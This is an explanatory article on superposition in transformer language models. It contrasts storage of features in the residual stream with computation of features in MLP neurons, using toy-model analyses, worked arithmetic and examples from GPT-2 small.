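# Superposition in the Residual Stream and Superposition in MLP Neurons

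## The residual stream, MLP neurons and two kinds of superposition

Superposition in a neural network means representing more features of an input than there are dimensions to represent them in. Language models seem to do this a great deal. It is a major obstacle for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. This work would be easiest if each coordinate of a model's internal vectors stood for one recognisable thing, and superposition rules that out. The earliest use of the term that Elhage, Hume and colleagues could find for *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) was in research on word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words, where the vector of an ambiguous word looked like a sum of vectors for its separate meanings.

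Superposition can occur in two main places in a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. One is the residual stream, the vector that carries information from layer to layer. The other is the hidden layer of each MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which contains the model's neurons. The residual stream only has to hold features for later use, while the neurons have to compute them. These are different problems, though people often talk about superposition as if it were a single phenomenon.

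### One layer of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each token position a transformer keeps one vector, the residual stream, which starts as a learned embedding of the token. Every layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP, which works on each position separately. Both read from the stream and add their result back to it, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus the output of every block so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

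Write $x$ for the residual stream at one position, just after the attention block has added its output. The MLP then computes

$$a = \sigma\big(W_{in}\,\gamma(x) + b_{in}\big), \qquad m = W_{out}\,a + b_{out}, \qquad x_{new} = x + m.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a normalisation that keeps the vector at a reasonable scale, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. In GPT-2, $\sigma$ is the GELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU. The ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The entries of $a$ are the activations of the MLP neurons, and $m$ is the MLP output.

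We can write the second equation as $m = b_{out} + \sum_i a_i w_i$, where $w_i$ is column $i$ of $W_{out}$. Each neuron therefore reads one direction in the residual stream (a row of $W_{in}$) and writes one direction (a column of $W_{out}$). Its activation sets how much of the write direction is added to the stream.

GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use a lot, gives a sense of scale. Hugging Face's default configuration for it has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a residual stream of 768 dimensions and 12 layers. According to Modular's *Step 01*, part of a tutorial on rebuilding the model, the hidden layer of each MLP is four times as wide as the stream. That makes 3,072 neurons per layer and 36,864 in all.

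The stream therefore connects many more neurons than it has dimensions. Halfway through GPT-2 small, 18,432 neurons have written to its 768 dimensions and another 18,432 have yet to read from them, which is 24 neurons per dimension on either side. Elhage and colleagues made the same calculation for a 50-layer transformer and got 100 per dimension, which is why they classed the residual stream as a "bottleneck activation".

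Newer models such as Llama 3 compute $a$ slightly differently, by multiplying two projections of the stream entry by entry. The neurons are still the entries of the hidden vector that $W_{out}$ maps back to the stream.

### Features, directions and interference

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. Neel Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, gives examples such as "this text is Python code" and "this token is the final token in the phrase 'Eiffel Tower'", and calls the idea fuzzy and non-rigorous. Researchers have not agreed on a more precise definition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes the feature as "a central yet elusive concept". Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, restrict the word to properties that most humans would recognise, whereas the toy-model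 paper by Elhage and colleagues leans towards properties that would each have a dedicated neuron in a sufficiently large model. Any claim that a model has more features than dimensions depends on what counts as a feature.

The usual working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. Give feature $i$ a direction $d_i$ of length one, and let $f_i$ be how strongly the feature is present. The activation vector is then a sum, $h = \sum_i f_i d_i$. To read feature $j$ back out, a later part of the model can take the dot product with its direction:

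$$d_j \cdot h = f_j + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i\,(d_i \cdot d_j).$$

The first term is the right answer and the second is interference, the error that other active features cause. Interference vanishes if all the directions are at right angles, but an $n$-dimensional space can hold at most $n$ such directions. In superposition, a model represents more than $n$ features, so some of their directions must overlap.

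The smallest case is three features in a plane, spaced evenly at 120 degrees. Each pair has a dot product of −½, so when one feature is present at strength 1, the other two both read −½ instead of 0. The three directions also sum to zero, so strengths of (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) produce the same vector. A researcher can't tell from the vector alone which strengths are correct and has to add an assumption, normally that few features are active at once, which favours (1, 0, 0).

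How bad interference is depends on whether features occur together. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two cases. Suppose the directions of features A and B have a dot product of 0.2. In alternating interference, only B is present, and A reads 0.2 when it should read 0. A threshold between 0.2 and 1 easily fixes this. In simultaneous interference, both are present and A reads 1.2. The model has to treat 1.2 the same as 1 while still distinguishing both from 0.2, and a GELU is much less suited to this. Simultaneous interference is also much rarer. If two independent features each occur on 1% of tokens, exactly one of them occurs on about 2% of tokens and both occur on 0.01%.

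That arithmetic is the basic reason to expect superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic data and found that superposition appeared once the features were sparse, meaning rarely active.

### Why neurons have special axes and the residual stream does not

If features are directions, are some directions likelier than others? For the residual stream, the architecture gives no reason to think so, and a short argument shows why. Choose any rotation $R$ of the 768-dimensional space. Apply it to the embeddings and to every matrix and bias that writes into the stream, and multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by the inverse rotation $R^T$. The stream now holds $Rx$ where it used to hold $x$, but each reader computes

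$$W_{in}R^{T}Rx = W_{in}x,$$

the same as before. Every neuron activation and every prediction is unchanged, while every coordinate of the residual stream is different. So "coordinate 412 of the residual stream" is an accident of bookkeeping. (The normalisation $\gamma$ does not spoil this. Its learned scales and its subtraction of the mean fold into the neighbouring matrices, and all that remains is division by a single number, which a rotation leaves alone.)

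The same trick fails for neurons because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two neurons have inputs (1, −1), a ReLU outputs (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the rotated network computes a different function.

A privileged basis is a set of coordinate axes that the architecture makes special, here by applying a nonlinearity to each coordinate separately. MLP neurons have a privileged basis, but the residual stream does not. Careful authors, including Gurnee and colleagues, therefore use "neuron" only for entries taken right after an elementwise nonlinearity, not for coordinates of the residual stream. Features that each have their own neuron can go through the nonlinearity without disturbing each other, so a privileged basis encourages features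 to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

In practice, the axes of the residual stream are not perfectly arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual dimensions, and found 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer that sometimes took extreme values. If the axes were arbitrary, large values should be spread over all coordinates. They then tested the rotation argument on a version of the model with a simplified normalisation, and found that a random rotation changed the loss by far less than the choice of random seed does. The special axes were therefore unnecessary for the model's performance, although something in training had produced them.

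The suspected cause was Adam, the standard optimizer, which rescales each parameter's update separately and so treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. Caples and Neuhaus tested this in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training the same 12-million-parameter model twice, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't favour any axes. They measured excess kurtosis, which is about 0 when the axes are arbitrary and grows when a few coordinates dominate. It passed 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with stochastic gradient descent, which took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This evidence seems fairly clean, at least for small models. They also mention early signs that learned features line up with the outlier coordinates, so "no privileged basis" is best read as a claim about the architecture. Even so, any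 given coordinate of the residual stream probably doesn't represent a feature.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, and a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. Polysemantic neurons can exist without superposition, so finding them does not prove that superposition is present.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, "this text is French" with strength $f$ and "this text is about cooking" with strength $c$. Both neurons sit at a baseline of 3, high enough for the nonlinearity to leave them alone, and

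$$a_1 = 3 + f + c, \qquad a_2 = 3 + f - c.$$

The first neuron's activation rises for both French and cooking, while the second's rises for French and falls for cooking, so anyone who inspects them one at a time will find both polysemantic. Yet the two features don't interfere, because their directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at right angles in a two-dimensional space. Their strengths can be recovered exactly with $f = (a_1 + a_2)/2 - 3$ and $c = (a_1 - a_2)/2$. The neurons are polysemantic only because the feature directions are at 45 degrees to the neuron axes.

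Superposition does imply that some neurons take part in representing several features, because the layer represents more features than it has neurons. But each feature need not be spread across several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. These neurons hold 200 features in superposition, yet each feature uses only one neuron. The rest of the model can distinguish a neuron's two meanings by the kind of text.

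A researcher can see polysemanticity in a single neuron, but proving superposition requires finding more features in a whole layer than the layer has neurons. Researchers mostly use two tools to find features that aren't visible in any single coordinate.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a label, such as whether a passage is in French. It learns a weight for each coordinate and adds up the weighted activations. A $k$-sparse probe can use at most $k$ neurons, so its accuracy is also some evidence of how concentrated the feature is. A probe can only test for a feature that someone has labelled. If it succeeds, it shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

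A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, separate network that takes an activation vector $h$, expands it into a much longer vector of units, most of them zero, and tries to rebuild $h$ from those:

$$u = g\big(W_{enc}(h - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}\,u + b_{pre},$$

where $g$ is a nonlinearity such as the ReLU. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises or limits the number of active units. Each unit, or latent, has a direction that it reads and a direction that it writes, and the hope is that latents match the model's own features. This is the "few features at once" assumption from the three-direction example put to work. A related tool, the transcoder, predicts an MLP's output from its input.

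### Storage and computation

Nanda introduced the distinction between two kinds of superposition, and his glossary says he invented the terms. Bottleneck superposition is for storage and happens in spaces that only linear maps write to and read from. He argues that it must be common because a residual stream of 768 dimensions has to distinguish some 50,000 vocabulary tokens, so features almost certainly outnumber dimensions. Neuron superposition is for computation and happens when $n$ neurons take part in computing more than $n$ features.

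Gurnee and colleagues make the same division under other names. They call superposition in the residual stream representational superposition and treat it as compression, because the model has already computed the feature and only needs to recover it later. They treat neuron superposition as one instance of computational superposition, a broader term because attention heads may also jointly implement more circuits than there are heads. The toy-model paper by Elhage and colleagues already contained the idea, but not these terms. It showed small networks storing features in superposition and, in a separate experiment, computing absolute values in superposition.

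In practice, the two kinds of superposition differ in how features interfere. In a bottleneck, one feature changes the reading of another by a fixed dot product times the first feature's strength, regardless of which other features are active. But a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(f_1 + f_2 - 1)$, where each feature is 0 or 1, outputs 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise. The contribution of $f_1$ therefore depends on $f_2$, and no single number describes their overlap. This quickly becomes complicated with many features per neuron. Nanda's intuition is that bottleneck superposition is therefore easier, but he says he has no idea whether it is easier for a model in practice. Gurnee and colleagues say that neuron superposition is less well understood.

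The residual stream is a bottleneck, and so are the vectors inside each attention head. A head compares a query vector at one position with key vectors at other positions to determine where to copy a value vector from. In GPT-2 small, the head computes these 64-dimensional vectors from the 768-dimensional residual stream. Like the stream, they have no privileged basis. The head uses queries and keys only through their dot product, which stays the same if both rotate together, and values pass only through linear maps.

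Features can be in superposition in the residual stream without being in superposition in the MLP neurons. If a GPT-2 small layer had 3,072 perfectly monosemantic neurons, one for each of 3,072 features, there would be no neuron superposition. But if the layer wrote all of those features to the residual stream, they would have to share 768 dimensions, with four times as many features as dimensions. Neuron superposition without residual stream superposition is harder to arrange. If a layer computed more than 3,072 features and wrote them all to the stream, they would be in superposition there too, because the stream is narrower than the layer.

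### What "superposition in the MLP" can mean

As that example shows, people use "MLP activations" to mean either the neuron activations $a$ or the MLP output $m$, and an observation about one does not carry over to the other. The MLP adds $m$ to the residual stream, so $m$ is in the same 768-dimensional space and the rotation argument applies to it in full. Each coordinate of $m$ is a mixture of all 3,072 neurons, so the coordinates would look polysemantic even if each neuron had only one meaning.

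| Vector | Dimensions in GPT-2 small | Privileged basis? | Kind of superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 768 | No, apart from optimizer effects | Bottleneck |
| Keys, queries and values | 64 per head | No | Bottleneck |
| MLP neuron activations | 3,072 per layer | Yes | Neuron |
| MLP output | 768 | No | Bottleneck |

Elhage and colleagues marked the two MLP vectors differently in their 2021 table of notation, one with a privileged basis and one without. Some later researchers overlooked this distinction. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons between neurons and learned dictionaries used coordinates of the MLP output to represent the neurons. In GPT-2 small, such a baseline would have 768 entries per layer, all of them output coordinates rather than neurons.

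## How the residual stream stores more features than it has dimensions

### Writing and reading

A block stores a feature in the residual stream by adding a multiple of that feature's direction. The stream holds $h = Wf$, where the columns of the matrix $W$ are the directions $d_1, \dots, d_N$ and the list $f$ contains the strengths of the $N$ features. In GPT-2 small, $W$ has 768 rows, and nothing in the architecture limits the number of columns. With more than 768 columns, different lists $f$ can produce the same $h$, as with the three directions in a plane, so storage works only if the lists that occur are easy to tell apart.

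A later neuron or attention head reads feature $j$ by taking the dot product of $h$ with $d_j$, which gives $f_j$ plus the interference $\sum_{i \neq j} f_i\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$. An inactive feature adds nothing to this sum, no matter how much its direction overlaps with $d_j$.

Two directions chosen at random in 768 dimensions typically have an overlap of about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. If we rotate the space so that the first direction lies along the first axis, their dot product is the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's 768 coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, all have the same average, so each averages 1/768. The typical overlap is about the square root of that average.

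Overlaps between random directions are negative as often as positive, so they partly cancel. If $k$ other features are active at strength 1, the typical error is $\sqrt{k/768}$, which is 0.16 for 20 features and 0.36 for 100. This formula doesn't include the total number of stored features, so storing more increases the error only to the extent that more are active at once.

Training can arrange features somewhat better than random directions would. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) studies toy models with far more features than dimensions. Typical overlaps in these models scale inversely with the square root of the dimension, as they do for random directions, but more important features end up closer to right angles with each other than less important ones. A weighted sum of squared overlaps mostly determines the loss.

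### The ReLU output model

Elhage and colleagues isolated the storage problem in a very small network, the ReLU output model. It compresses the feature strengths into $h$, reads each one back along its own direction, adds a bias and applies a ReLU:

$$h = Wf, \qquad f' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}Wf + b).$$

(The paper uses $x$ and $x'$ for $f$ and $f'$.) The off-diagonal entries of $W^TW$ are the overlaps $d_i \cdot d_j$. The diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the directions, and here those lengths are learned during training. The model stores a feature if its direction has a length near 1 and drops the feature if the length is near 0.

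The data are synthetic. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises

$$L = \sum_{f}\sum_i I_i\,(f_i - f'_i)^2,$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ costs. Sparsity and importance are separate properties. A rare feature can matter a lot when it does occur.

When a model has five features to store in two dimensions, the number it stores depends on how sparse they are. If the features are always active, the model stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four, as two antipodal pairs (features that point in exactly opposite directions). At 90% it stores all five as a pentagon. A model with 20 features and five dimensions also moves from right angles to antipodal pairs to denser packings as sparsity increases, and its most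 important features are the last to share dimensions.

### Why the linear version never shows superposition

Without the ReLU, the same network only ever stores as many features as it has dimensions, at any level of sparsity. To explain this, Elhage and colleagues adapted an earlier analysis of linear networks, which gives a loss of roughly

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert d_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(d_i\cdot d_j)^2.$$

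The first sum falls as the model stores more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap.

Suppose a model has one dimension for two equally important features. If it stores one and drops the other, the loss is 1. If it stores both at full length in opposite directions, the first sum is 0 but the second is 2. Shortening both directions until their squared lengths add up to 1 only reduces the total loss to 1. Sharing the dimension is therefore no better than storing one feature, and if one feature is even slightly more important, storing only that one gives a lower loss.

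Making every feature rarer doesn't help the linear model, because it shrinks the benefit of storing features and the interference between them by the same factor. The sign of an overlap doesn't matter either, because the loss squares the overlap.

### What the ReLU changes

With a ReLU the sign matters a great deal. When features are very sparse, most non-empty inputs contain a single active feature, so these inputs dominate the loss. If feature $i$ is active at strength 1, the loss on such inputs is

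$$L_1 = \sum_i I_i\big(1-\text{ReLU}(\lVert d_i\rVert^2+b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(d_i\cdot d_j+b_j)^2.$$

A negative overlap now causes no error, because the ReLU turns the false reading into a correct zero. A small positive overlap also causes no error if the bias is negative enough to push the reading below zero.

However, the bias lowers the correct readings too. In a pentagon, each direction has an overlap of −0.81 with two of the others, which the ReLU removes, and of 0.31 with its two neighbours. Stretching every direction to a squared length of 1.45 and setting every bias to −0.45 removes the interference with the neighbours. A lone feature at strength 1 then gives a reading of 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, and its neighbours give 0. But the same feature at strength 0.5 gives a reading of only 0.28.

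This arrangement therefore works perfectly for features that are either on or off, but poorly for features that vary in strength. Gurnee and colleagues note more generally that a small value of the right feature can look just like a large value of an interfering one. The trained pentagons, whose features did vary in strength, had only a slight negative bias.

How much of this carries over to language models is uncertain, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. They suspect that the neat geometric shapes are partly a quirk of the toy setting. The trade-off between storing more features and having more interference seems safer to generalise than the pentagons.

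### Two features in one dimension

An antipodal pair stores two non-negative features in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, and reads them back with $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$.

| $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $h$ | Reading of $f_1$ | Reading of $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The readings are exact whenever at most one feature is active. When both features are active, each reading is too low by the smaller of the two strengths. No decoder could get both of the last two rows right, because they have the same $h$.

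If two features occur independently, each on 1% of tokens, then in 10,000 tokens there are on average 198 where only one feature occurs and the code represents it correctly, and one where both occur and the code fails.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the antipodal code with giving the whole dimension to one feature and dropping the other. Each feature is 0 or 1 and is active with probability $p$. Always reading the dropped feature as 0 gives an expected squared error of $p$, while the antipodal code gives a total of $2p^2$. When $p$ is 1%, the antipodal code's error is fifty times smaller (0.0002 against 0.01). It has the lower error whenever $p$ is below one half, or below one third if the dropped feature is read as its average instead of 0.

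Elhage and colleagues also trained networks of this size while varying sparsity and the second feature's importance. The networks either dropped the second feature, stored it in an antipodal pair with the first, or gave it the whole dimension, with fairly sharp boundaries between these outcomes. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved the version without biases and found another regime. When both features are common and important, they can get nearly the same weight, about $1/\sqrt{2}$ each, with the same sign, so the model can't distinguish them.

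### Linear and nonlinear decoders

What if a reader of $h = f_1 - f_2$ can only multiply by a number and add a constant? Suppose that the features are independent with the same variance $v$. Then $h$ has variance $2v$ and its covariance with $f_1$ is $v$, so the squared correlation is

$$\frac{v^2}{v \cdot 2v} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

Any linear decoder therefore leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. The best one estimates $f_1$ as $h/2$ plus a constant. For rare features, the constants are close to zero, so $f_1 = 0.8$ alone gives readings of about 0.4 for $f_1$ and −0.4 for the other feature. Making the features rarer doesn't help, just as it doesn't in the linear toy model. But with the ReLU decoder and 0-or-1 features, the unexplained share is $p/(1-p)$, or about 1% when each feature occurs on 1% of tokens.

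Shi and colleagues show that for $N$ uncorrelated features of equal variance in $n$ dimensions, a linear decoder leaves an average of at least $1 - n/N$ of the features' variance unexplained. For 50,000 such features in 768 dimensions, that is over 98%.

A reading can be useful even if it scores very poorly on explained variance. A feature that is either 0 or 1 and occurs on one token in 10,000 has a variance of about 0.0001. If one other feature is active on a typical token, with an overlap of 0.036, the squared error is 0.0013, thirteen times the variance. But 0.036 is easy to distinguish from 1, and a threshold at 0.5 would remove the error entirely.

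A linear probe that predicts a feature's strength can score badly even when the feature is present and a nonlinear readout could recover it. Probes that only classify are less prone to this problem because they apply a threshold to their linear output.

A sparse-optimisation decoder is more powerful than a ReLU. It searches for a small set of active features that adds up to $h$, and under suitable conditions it needs fewer dimensions than a linear decoder to recover the same number of active features. A transformer layer can't run such a search in one step because it has a linear map followed by a nonlinearity. The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder has the same form.

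### Alternating and simultaneous interference

The antipodal pair has both kinds of interference. When only $f_1$ is active, the raw reading of $f_2$ is negative instead of zero. The ReLU removes this alternating interference. When both features are active, each lowers the other's reading, and the ReLU can't undo this simultaneous interference.

As features become sparser, simultaneous interference falls faster than alternating interference. For independent features that each occur with small probability $p$, alternating interference has probability about $2p$ and simultaneous interference has probability $p^2$. Gurnee and colleagues add that the benefit of representing a feature is also proportional to $p$. If features become ten times rarer, the benefit and the alternating interference both shrink tenfold, while the simultaneous interference shrinks a hundredfold.

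Sparsity alone never makes alternating interference worth tolerating. A nonlinearity has to remove that interference first, and sparsity then makes any remaining interference tolerable. The linear toy model fails because it has no nonlinearity.

Mutually exclusive features are the easiest to store because they are never active together, which rules out simultaneous interference. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of features for particular phrases, since a token can't be the end of both "social security" and "prime factors". These features are also either on or off, so a threshold works well.

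In principle, even a plane can hold a hundred features if their directions are spaced 3.6 degrees apart. When one feature is active, the readout is 1 along its own direction and 0.998 along its nearest neighbours. A bias between the two values separates them, but the margin is only 0.002. A little noise from elsewhere in the model would swamp that difference, so real storage presumably needs much wider margins.

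Toy models take advantage of the fact that some features never occur together. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a toy model on two sets of 100 features, with only one set in use on any input. Overlaps between the sets varied more than overlaps within them, and some of those between the sets were very large and negative. In *200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, Nanda speculates that language models do something similar in the residual stream by storing the features specific to each genre of text in the same dimensions and using a separate genre feature to tell them apart.

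### Features that occur together

Correlated features should interfere with each other the most, since they are often active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models put correlated features at right angles when there was room. With less room, the models put them at smaller angles, so that the interference was positive rather than negative. With even less, the models merged them into one direction.

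Interference between correlated features can also be useful. Suppose two features always have the same strength $s$, and both are stored along the same direction as vectors of length $1/\sqrt{2}$. The total along that direction is then $\sqrt{2}\,s$, and reading either feature gives exactly $s$ without any nonlinearity. Half of that reading comes from the feature itself and half from interference by the other feature. Two features that never differ could be considered a single feature, but a weaker form of the effect remains when the correlation is imperfect.

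In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested this on real text. Their features were the presence or absence of 10,000 common words in passages from Wikipedia, and their network had the same form as the ReLU output model. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters instead of spreading apart. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but came back when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. This makes sense because storing correlated features so that they reinforce each other takes smaller weights. In the example above, the squared lengths add up to 1 instead of the 2 needed to store the features separately.

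The months of the year formed a circle, with seasonal words near the months they occur with, so "December" added to the value read out for "Christmas". When December appears without Christmas, this contribution is a false positive that the ReLU and a negative bias have to suppress.

Prieto and colleagues call superposition linear when a linear decoder can recover a feature to a chosen accuracy, and non-linear when only a non-linear decoder can. Their results show that the account is incomplete for text, where features are heavily correlated, so it is probably a mistake to treat every overlap in a language model as noise. The results don't contradict the account for sparse, independent features.

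### What cleans up interference in a transformer

The toy model applies its ReLU after the compressed vector, when the features are read out. Nanda first tried applying it to the compressed vector itself, which he calls "totally wrong-headed" in hindsight. The trained model learned biases so large that the hidden ReLUs always fired and had no effect, then cancelled those biases at the output. The compressed vector only has to carry features the model already has, so a nonlinearity there is a hindrance.

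The residual stream has no nonlinearity to separate signal from interference. The normalisation before each block doesn't separate them either, because it divides all readings by the same number. The components that read the stream must therefore filter out the interference.

An MLP neuron is the closest match to the toy model. It takes a dot product with the stream, adds a bias and applies a nonlinearity. The GELU in GPT-2 removes interference less thoroughly than a ReLU. It turns an input of −0.5 into −0.15 and gets close to zero only for more negative inputs, such as −3, which becomes −0.004. The neuron also removes interference only from its own activation, so the interference remains in the stream for every other component that reads from it.

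Attention heads use a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the results, so that the attention weights add up to 1. If one earlier position matches a head's query with a score of 10, and interference gives 100 other positions a score of 1 each, the matching position still gets about 99% of the attention. The softmax only reduces interference in the attention weights, though. The head copies the value vectors linearly, along with any interference they contain.

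The softmax at the output is the last step that cleans up interference. It turns a score for each vocabulary token into a probability. Nanda's example is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated text by copying an earlier token. The head must encode which of about 50,000 tokens to copy in a 64-dimensional value vector, where random directions typically overlap by $1/\sqrt{64}$, or 0.125.

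He suspects that the output softmax helps this work, and a rough calculation suggests that it could. If the correct token gets a score of 20, random overlaps would give the wrong tokens scores of around ±2.5. Even with 50,000 wrong tokens, the correct one would get over 99% of the probability.

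## How an MLP layer computes more features than it has neurons

Storing features is a linear job, but computing new ones isn't. Suppose a model has the features "this text is French" ($x_1$) and "this text is about cooking" ($x_2$), each 0 or 1, and needs a new feature that is 1 only for French text about cooking. No weighted sum of the two can produce it. For any function $g = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + c$,

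$$g(1,1) - g(1,0) - g(0,1) + g(0,0) = 0,$$

while a logical AND gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Something nonlinear has to supply the difference, and in an MLP that is the neurons.

A single neuron can compute one AND, as the earlier example $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ showed. With GPT-2's GELU, the same neuron outputs about 0.84 when both features are active, 0 when only one is, and −0.16 when neither is, which is less clean but still usable. However, a layer can't use a separate neuron for every AND, because a thousand features have 499,500 pairs and an MLP layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons.

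Suppose the neuron also reads a third feature and computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 1)$. Switching on $x_1$ now adds 0 to the output if the other two features are off, and 1 if at least one of them is on. Unlike interference in the residual stream, the effect of $x_1$ therefore depends on which other features are active. An output of 2 means that all three features are active, but an output of 1 could come from any of three pairs, and identifying the pair requires the outputs of the other neurons in the layer.

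### Absolute values on shared neurons

Elhage and colleagues needed a task that forces a network to use its hidden ReLUs, because a network that only has to copy its inputs finds ways around them. They chose the absolute value. The network is

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_1x), \qquad y' = \text{ReLU}(W_2h + b),$$

and it should output $|x_i|$ for every feature $x_i$. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise lies between −1 and 1. The input and output have one coordinate per feature, so nothing is in superposition there. Only the hidden layer is too small.

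If features don't share neurons, computing the absolute value of each feature takes two neurons, because $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. One neuron is active when $x$ is positive and the other when $x$ is negative. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with three features and six neurons, and it learned this circuit.

They then trained networks with 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features without sharing. Each feature was 20% less important than the one before it. When the features were dense (often active), each neuron represented a single feature. Leaving out the other features loses little, since the top 20 carry about 99% of the total importance. When the features were sparse enough, each neuron represented several features, and the network computed usable absolute values for more features than it could have without sharing neurons. We can't tell from the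 loss how much the sharing helped, because making features sparser also changes the task.

At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic, while some of the others became highly polysemantic.

Many neurons also had one primary feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with small weights. Take a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + 0.2\,x_2)$. Since $x_2$ is at most 1, any activation above 0.2 requires $x_1$ to be active. Someone who looks only at the inputs that activate this neuron most strongly will conclude that it represents only $x_1$, because $x_2$ alone produces only weak activations. Elhage and colleagues point out that language model neurons often behave similarly, with a clear meaning when they activate strongly and a jumble of meanings when they activate weakly. They call the resemblance suggestive, which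 seems about right, since the jumble could have other causes.

### Asymmetric weights and inhibition

Elhage and colleagues traced the weights of one absolute-value network that had only a few shared neurons. They found a repeated pattern, which they call asymmetric superposition, that helps explain how two features can share a neuron without both being ruined.

Suppose one neuron handles both the positive side of $x_1$ and the negative side of $x_2$ by computing $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, with an output weight of 1 to each feature. If $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, both outputs get 1, although the second should get 0. If $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = -1$, both outputs get 1 again, although the first should get 0.

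The trained network used unequal weights instead. The neuron computes

$$n = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2)$$

and adds $\tfrac12 n$ to the first output and $2n$ to the second. Each feature still gets the correct value when it is active alone, because $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$ and $\tfrac12 \times 2 = 1$. But the interference is now lopsided. An input of $x_2 = -1$ adds only ¼ to the first output, while an input of $x_1 = 1$ adds 4 to the second.

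No choice of weights can make both errors small. If the input weights are $a$ and $-b$, the output weights have to be $1/a$ and $1/b$ to give the right answers, so the errors are $a/b$ and $b/a$. Their product is always 1, so reducing one error increases the other.

It put the error where another neuron could cancel it. In the simplest version, this other neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ and writes to the second output with a weight of −5. When only $x_1$ is active, with $x_1 = 1$, the second output receives 4 − 5 = −1, which the output ReLU turns into the correct 0. Any inhibitory weight of −4 or below works here, because the output ReLU sets negative values to 0.

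| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Shared neuron | First output | Second output | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | ReLU(4 − 5) = 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | ReLU(1 − 0) = 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 2.5 | 1.25 | ReLU(5 − 5) = 0 | 1, 1 |

The remaining error of ¼ is small, at least when only one feature is active. The last row shows that when $x_1$ is strongly positive, the inhibition also removes a genuine $x_2$. For sparse features, the benefit outweighs this loss because the two are rarely active together.

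The pattern saves neurons only if the inhibiting neuron also does other useful work. Otherwise it takes two neurons, which could compute these two halves separately with no error. Elhage and colleagues also found a few weights that the pattern doesn't explain, which they believe act as small conditional biases.

### Six ANDs on four neurons

A layer can also share neurons by assigning each feature to several of them and combining their outputs afterwards. Four binary features A, B, C and D have six pairs, so computing the AND of each pair separately takes six neurons. Four neurons are enough if at most two features are active at once.

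Each neuron reads three of the features with a weight of 1 and has a bias of −1:

$$n_1 = \text{ReLU}(A+B+C-1), \quad n_2 = \text{ReLU}(A+B+D-1),$$
$$n_3 = \text{ReLU}(A+C+D-1), \quad n_4 = \text{ReLU}(B+C+D-1).$$

Every pair of features appears together in exactly two neurons, and we read the pair's AND by averaging those two. For AB this is $(n_1 + n_2)/2$, and for CD it is $(n_3 + n_4)/2$.

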